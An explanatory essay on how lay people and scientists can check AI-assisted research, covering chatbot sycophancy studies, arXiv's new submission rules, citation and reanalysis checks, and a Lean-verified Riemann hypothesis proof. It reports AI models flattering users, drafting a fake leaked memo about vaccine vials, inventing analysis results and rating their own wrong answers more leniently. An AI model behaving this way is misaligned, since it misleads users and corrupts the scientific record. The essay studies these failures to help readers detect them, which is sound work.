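Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how such conversations develop. They had another AI model, Kimi K2, play a suggestible user, and left the chatbot's replies unscripted. Each conversation began with one of 14 openings, including conspiracy theories, delusions of grandeur and pseudo-scientific speculation, and ran for 20 exchanges. They tested two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the ordinary chat window and through the programming interface that developers use. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants checked every reply for behaviours such as flattery, pushing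 back and treating a delusion as fact, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

A conversation about vaccines with ChatGPT-4o shows how a chatbot that agrees with its user can produce something that looks like evidence. The chatbot told the simulated user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy—you're mapping a structural blind spot". It offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, wrote it, and said that it "looks and reads like a real internal leak". It then suggested a fake official denial. A real user could have ended up with several documents, all written by the chatbot. An amateur physicist can collect derivations, charts and a formatted paper the same way.

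Repeated approval feels like growing evidence, but it adds very little if the chatbot approves of almost everything. Suppose that one amateur theory in 1,000 is right, and that a chatbot praises 95% of right theories and 90% of wrong ones. After *n* favourable replies,

odds that the theory is right = (1 / 999) × (0.95 / 0.90)ⁿ

Ten favourable replies raise the chance that the idea is right from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 580, and even that assumes the replies are independent, which they are not. Someone who treats each reply as three-to-one evidence, as they might with a knowledgeable friend, ends up about 98% sure. These figures are invented, but the same gap appears whenever a source agrees with nearly everyone.

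Kirgis and colleagues found ChatGPT-5 much better than ChatGPT-4o, which scored three times as high for harmful behaviours per reply in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 still scored nearly one point per reply for flattery, which could mean mild flattery almost every time or strong flattery in one reply out of three. It flattered the user more often than it disagreed. On average it rarely raised the emotional stakes, but it did so a good deal in a few conversations.

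Chatbots also have no way to check what a user tells them. When the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance, and then at the hospital, ChatGPT-5 kept chatting and responded positively. It would likewise be unable to tell whether an amateur's home experiment had really given the reported result.

The audit cannot show how many people end up like Brooks. Its users were simulated, 20 exchanges is a small fraction of 300 hours, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). Both models are now out of date, and the results may not apply to their successors. Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the programming interface with an earlier test from August. In August harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones, and in October it was the other way round, although the model's name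 was the same. A chatbot that is suitably critical one month may therefore not be so the next.

Asking a chatbot to look for errors works better than asking it for reassurance, but has a similar weakness. Price and Barreto routinely feed a proof back to ChatGPT, have it find mistakes and try again, and stop when it reports that the proof looks correct. Castelvecchi notes that models miss many errors and flag some that do not exist. If an unreliable check is repeated until the proof passes, even a wrong proof will eventually pass. Price and Barreto then gave their best candidates to people and software that could reject them, whereas Brooks did so only at the end.

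### What reaches repositories and journals

People often post claims of new results, true and false, on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in mathematics, physics and computer science. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is plausible research but do not review it in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026.

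The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. If a moderator spent five minutes on each paper, the month's submissions would take about 3,400 hours, the work of about 21 full-time staff.

The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) blames AI for most of the growth, while Boboris writes more cautiously that AI tools are helping to drive it. The timing supports both claims, but the totals do not show how many papers involved AI or how many came from lay people. Boboris also reports that open repositories are receiving more submissions per author each month. This suggests that the growth comes at least as much from people who already publish writing more papers as from outsiders.

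arXiv has tightened its rules four times since the autumn of 2025.

| Date | Change | Effect on a lay author |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review before arXiv will take them | An overview of a computing topic needs a journal's or conference's approval first |
| 21 January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field | Small, since people without a university email address already needed one |
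| May 2026 | Authors who submit AI output they have not checked face a one-year ban, and afterwards need acceptance by a peer-reviewed venue | Larger than for professionals, because a lay author can check less |
| 1 October 2026 | Two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers included in the count | Small, unless the author sends everything a chatbot writes |

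The January rule mainly affected newcomers at universities. Until then, an email address from a reputable institution was enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was an attempt to stem fraudulent submissions. So an institutional address was no longer a reliable filter, and arXiv put affiliated newcomers under the rule that already applied to outsiders.

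Moderators can enforce the May rule only when authors leave traces of chatbot use. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives the example of a chatbot's note, left in a paper, asking the author to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". A careful cheat would delete the note. The ban still establishes that authors answer for every word they submit, as the technology site TNW points out. That principle is hard on lay people acting in good faith. Price, for example, could not have vouched for the proof of problem 1196 himself, so under this rule he would have been right to find someone who could before submitting it.

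The October limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not all its authors. telescoper expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting. A group of ten could post 20 papers a month, while someone working alone could post two. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for using AI.

Journals have the same problem, and it takes them more time because a referee must read a paper closely. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told Castelvecchi that AI can produce convincing work whose errors take a long time to find, and that several journal editors have "horror stories". Many journals already require authors to disclose AI use, but hardly any papers do so. Two of arXiv's new rules may add to journals' workload, because they require computer science review articles and later work by banned authors to go through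 peer review first.

### Openness and screening

The strongest evidence for admitting outsiders is that some of them are right. A rule that admitted only people with university posts would have excluded Price, whose result interested specialists who had worked on the problem for years. Avasthi (2026), a biologist and advocate of open science, objects to the October limit on broader grounds, arguing that volunteer hours now determine how much science enters the record each month. She also argues that AI-assisted work remains human science because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. That holds for the researchers she has in mind, who understand the analyses they run overnight. It is less clear for lay people, who can choose a question but often cannot judge the answer.

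Endorsement also depends on whom an author knows. A newcomer in a university department can ask a colleague, whereas an amateur has to write to strangers who receive many such letters. An independent researcher's *Open Letter* (April 2026) argues that the requirement systematically disadvantages some groups. By the researcher's account, arXiv answered a disclosure of disability and a request for accommodation with "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposes that arXiv hold unendorsed papers in a provisional state while its own staff review them. That would be fairer to authors, but it would add to the work of staff who already have too much.

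That shortage is the first argument for screening. According to arXiv's page on *Math Endorsement*, endorsement is meant to verify that contributors belong to the scientific community in a way that can grow with the site. A moderator cannot tell in five minutes whether a 20-page derivation is right, and can no longer spot weak papers by their clumsy presentation. Moderators therefore have more reason than before to ask who wrote a paper and whether anyone competent has read it.

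In Price's case, screening did little harm. He posted the proof on the Erdős problems website, which has no such barrier and where specialists read the comments. Boris Alexeev and colleagues later described the work in a preprint on arXiv. His idea succeeded because the right experts would see it there and it was easy to test. Most fields offer neither advantage. A lay person with a new theory of dementia has no list of open questions to answer, no forum where specialists check replies, and no program that can verify the theory.

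Screening by affiliation is therefore easier to defend for work that is slow to check than for work a computer can check. A repository could admit any mathematical proof that passes a proof checker, from anyone, although someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. For other work, arXiv could try the provisional route with one paper per person, then compare how often moderators reject papers from unaffiliated authors and from newcomers with university addresses. If the two rates were similar, the personal endorsement requirement would be keeping outsiders away without saving moderators much time.

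## How someone can check a result they could not have produced

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. For a problem like this, even a chatbot that is usually wrong is useful, because the user can throw away the wrong answers.

Some scientific outputs can be checked directly. A researcher can test a protocol for copying a piece of DNA by running it, and a reader can open a cited paper and look for the claim. A statistical result is harder to check because "p = 0.02" doesn't show whether the test suited the experiment, so a checker has to go back over much of the reasoning behind it. Scientists in OpenAI's study followed up in the chat on only about a third of their requests, and errors such as a missing step are easy to overlook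 in a quick read.

### Opening the cited passage

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented sources from real sources that do not support the claim they are cited for. A working link shows only that the source exists.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports on 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page, and another model judged whether the page supported the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The program attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so some of the failures are probably sentences that the citation was not meant to support. Accuracy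 was between 78% and 94% on a benchmark that used another method. Newer models may do better, but at 94% accuracy, about one cited claim in 17 would still lack support.

Letting the models search more made their citations worse. GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% with a limit of two searches or other tool calls to 17% with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, although the links still worked. A long report with many references therefore needs more spot checks than a short one.

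Anyone can open a link and search the page for the number in the claim. Noticing that the experiment used rats, or that the number describes only a subgroup, takes some familiarity with the subject. Even a passage that supports the claim may come from a weak study. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. For now, readers have to judge for themselves whether the source is reliable.

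### Running the code again

Rerunning a script shows whether the reported numbers come from the data, which matters because a chatbot can skip the analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested AI agents as data analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others repeated published findings from their training instead of analysing the file.

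A user who cannot program can save the script, open a new chat, upload the script with the original file and ask the chatbot to run it unchanged. Without that instruction, the model may rewrite the code, and the user will not know which version gave which number. The biologist can also do a cruder check without AI, by counting the mice in each group and recomputing the two averages in a spreadsheet. If the script used 160 rows and there are only 40 mice, something went wrong.

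Rerunning a bad method reproduces its numbers as reliably as rerunning a good one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to recompute the results of ten studies from a leading management journal. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, but many of the conclusions did not hold when the agents tried other valid analyses.

### Reading the provenance record

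Anthropic announced Claude Science, its workbench for scientists, on 30 June 2026. Its provenance records are among the features that early users liked best. Mackenzie interviewed three of these users in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, who used it mainly for literature reviews, said it recorded how it derived each fact and which prompts led to the review. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, liked that it showed its code and its reason for each step.

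The reviews still contained mistakes, and Lecoq's team had to look for them. Claude Science could not read papers behind paywalls, and Lecoq only partly succeeded in getting it to weigh a paper's quality. All three scientists planned to keep using it, but Anthropic had given at least two of them early access, so they are not a random sample of users.

Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) promises results that can be "traced, reproduced, and defended". It reports that 79% of the scientists Anthropic interviewed named trust and reliability as their main barrier to using AI. A good record lets someone trace and reproduce a result, but to defend it they need to know why the method was right.

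Reading a record of an analysis takes more skill than keeping one. A user who cannot read Python can follow the descriptions in words and notice, for example, that the agent deleted two mice from the data. Missing steps are harder to notice because the record doesn't show them. To help find them, the user can ask the chatbot to list, in ordinary words, everything the analysis assumes about how the experiment was done. If the list includes "each mouse received the drug separately from the others", the biologist will know that it is false, even without knowing why it matters statistically. This works only if the chatbot includes the assumption in its list.

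### Asking a second model

During testing, users of Claude Science asked for a "replication" button that makes the AI review its own output sceptically. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that it noticeably improved accuracy. However, *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question about a medical image if the answer was their own. The six models tested did not know which model had written each answer, and the result held after the researchers allowed for differences in how lenient the models were and how easy the errors were to miss.

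A model from another company is a better choice, but it is not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Suppose two models each miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time. Both would miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and 30% of the time if they always missed the same cases. The true figure will usually be somewhere between.

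AI reviewers catch some errors. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each one and rejected about a third for faults such as invented results or measuring the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of an effect.

The wording of a request can also affect the result. Bertran and colleagues told some of their AI analysts that the hypothesis was implausible, and encouraged others to keep trying analyses until one supported it. The share that found support differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Telling the analysts only that the hypothesis was plausible made a modest difference. A biologist probably does little harm by mentioning a hope that a drug works, but may well get a favorable analysis by asking for one.

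Agreement among AI analysts can also be misleading. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the spread of their answers. Showing the analysts the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, but largely because they copied those reports.

### Repeating the analysis with other choices

Most datasets allow several reasonable analyses. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all of them and see how often the conclusion holds. This used to take a lot of work. Gao and Xiao cite a finance project in which 164 teams put in a combined 27 years of work, approximately. Their own system costs tens of dollars and takes a few hours of computing per paper.

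One agent lists the choices an analyst could have made. Another discards invalid options before anyone has seen a result, so that nobody can pick options to get the answer they want. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks its work. In eight of the ten papers, fewer than half of the valid combinations kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published effect. The effect usually kept its direction but often lost significance.

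In two of the papers, the choice that did most to overturn the conclusion was whether to group the observations at the level at which the treatment varied, which is closely related to the problem with the cages. Only 9% of the valid combinations in one paper and 3% in the other kept the published result.

A low score does not prove that a paper is wrong, because the agents also decided which options were valid, and a specialist might disagree with their choices. The agents may also overlook an option. In the pilot, the AI analysts explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had.

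The biologist can ask a chatbot for a small version of this. One alternative is to average the four mice in each cage and compare five cages with five, which takes a minute in a spreadsheet. The p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.15. The biologist then knows that the conclusion depends on how the data are analyzed, and can take a precise question to a statistician.

### Testing on data with a known answer

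An analysis should find no effect where none is possible. If the biologist weighed the mice before giving them the drug, the same script should find no difference between the groups' weights at that point. This placebo test was the decisive check for one of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, but passing it is weak evidence. With the cages as in this example, the faulty script would wrongly report a difference in about 23% of such tests instead of the intended 5%, so it would still pass more than three-quarters of them.

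Shuffling the groups is a much better test. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten cages get the drug. The biologist can ask the chatbot to relabel the cages in all 252 ways, keep the measurements as they are, and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. In this example that would happen about 38 times, or 15%, the same as the corrected p-value. The biologist doesn't need a formula for cages, because cage-mates stay together in every shuffle and the shuffled data keep the resemblance between them.

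The shuffle has to match how the animals got the drug. If the chatbot shuffles individual mice, it will get about 2% and appear to confirm the original mistake. The biologist knows that the drug went into the drinking water of whole cages, and only has to tell the chatbot. The test also assumes that the cages that got the drug were chosen at random. For more complicated experiments, such as those with repeated weighings or cages that arrived in batches, a statistician has to decide what to shuffle.

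### Repeating the experiment

Collecting new data is the only check here that does not depend on the original measurements. It can reveal a faulty sensor, a mislabelled cage or a chance result, none of which show up in the code. But repeating the experiment takes weeks of work, more animals and laboratory skills that a chatbot cannot supply.

A repeat experiment still needs a correct analysis. If the drug does nothing and the biologist uses the same faulty script on forty new mice, she will get a significant effect in the same direction about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% with a correct test. Repeating the experiment also repeats any flaw in its design. If the treated cages stand on the warmer shelf both times, the false result will probably recur.

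| Check on the mouse analysis | What the biologist can do alone | Does the cage error show? | Where a statistician helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited passage | Read what the source recommends | Only if the source mentions cages | Judging whether the advice fits this experiment |
| Run the code again | Rerun the script, count the mice, recompute the averages | No | Rarely needed |
| Read the record | Compare the stated assumptions with what happened | If the record states that the mice are independent | Spotting a missing step |
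| Ask a second model | Give another company's chatbot the script and a full account of the experiment | Probably, if the account mentions the cages | Settling disagreements between models |
| Try other choices | Compare cage averages | Yes | Deciding which versions are valid |
| Shuffle the groups | Ask for whole cages to change places | Yes | Designs with repeated measurements or batches |
| Repeat the experiment | Treat new mice | Usually, if the drug does nothing | Deciding how many cages to use |

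A biologist can do all of these checks without programming, but several work only if the biologist mentions the cages. The most useful thing a non-programmer can do is therefore to describe the experiment in far more detail than the question seems to need. An hour with a statistician is most useful before the experiment, while more cages can still be added.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof is the limiting case, because a computer can check the whole argument and nobody has to follow it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function called zeta whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. In symbols, it states that

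if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge had a written version of about 60,000 pages but considered it unreadable, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of checked mathematics, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they did it.

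Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independent proof checkers then went through every step. These programs can have faults, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a number of them in 2026. Breitner had just written a new checker, formally proven never to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

A checker confirms only that the code proves the theorem it states. People still had to make sure that this theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. The community put that line in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

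Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Mathlib's version also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. Lean requires a function to have a value at every point, so the library assigns an arbitrary one there. If that value were zero, the statement without the exclusion would be false for a reason unrelated to primes.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simpler example. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean allows the numbers to be zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A reader has to go through some 5,600 lines of definitions to know what the code for the classification of finite simple groups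 states.

A lay person could repeat much of the check of the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and the commands. The fastest proof checker needed about 50 GB of memory and under four minutes on a computer with 64 processor threads. Understanding the one-line statement requires an undergraduate course in mathematics. Judging whether Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct requires an expert, so other readers have to trust the experts who examined it.

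People may learn little from 17 million lines, but that doesn't make the theorem any less certain. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, fairly object that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. Checking by computer is no longer limited to famous problems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

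### Why data have no proof checker

Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist, points out in the blog post *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that an AI system working in Lean can try any approach without risk because Lean rejects the ones that fail. Empirical scientists cannot do this because they can never be fully certain of their data.

A program can prove that a script computes a t-test correctly, but not that the scales worked, that someone copied the weights into the right rows, or that the forty mice were independent. In mathematics, people need to confirm once that the formal statement matches the conjecture. In a mouse study, the same kind of question comes up at almost every step, and answering it requires checks in the animal house that software cannot make.

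Even perfect data from forty animals can only make it more or less likely that a drug works in mice in general, or in people, which is usually what researchers want to know. Proof checkers may help more in physics, which is closer to mathematics, because much of the work is getting the derivations right.

### Who answers for the result

Under publishers' rules, authors are responsible for checking AI output. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. Chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the work. ICMJE insists on human review because AI can produce authoritative-sounding output that is wrong (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in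 Publishing*).

The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* says that its journals may ask authors for their prompts and the outputs. Authors who kept a provenance record can easily provide these, but those who worked in a dozen chat windows may not be able to.

arXiv has the strictest wording. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however the contents were generated (Research Information). The one-year ban needs "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references that do not exist, as the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026) reported. The script that ignores the cages would never trigger it. Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, advised researchers to treat the rule as real, although Dietterich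 had announced it on X and not on a formal arXiv page.

Funders regulate the use of AI in grant applications more than in analysis. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's own ideas, and limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

These rules are easy to break unnoticed, since only about one paper in a thousand declares any use of AI. They are also vague about what responsibility requires. Anyone can accept the blame for a paper, but if responsibility means personally checking every part, many specialists would fail too, because a geneticist on a team of ten seldom checks the statistician's code. In practice, teams meet the duty by having somebody competent check each part.

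Non-specialists can vouch for the parts of a result they understand and rely on other people or tools for the rest. A biologist can vouch for the mice, the cages and the measurements, and ask a statistician to vouch for the statistical test. An amateur can rely on a proof checker to verify a proof if someone else has already written and examined the formal statement. DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection could supply that statement for some open problems.

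Someone analyzing data with nobody to ask is in the weakest position to check a result. They can still open the citations, rerun the script and shuffle the groups. They can also publish the script and the spreadsheet, including the cage numbers, so that a reader who knows statistics can find any mistakes.
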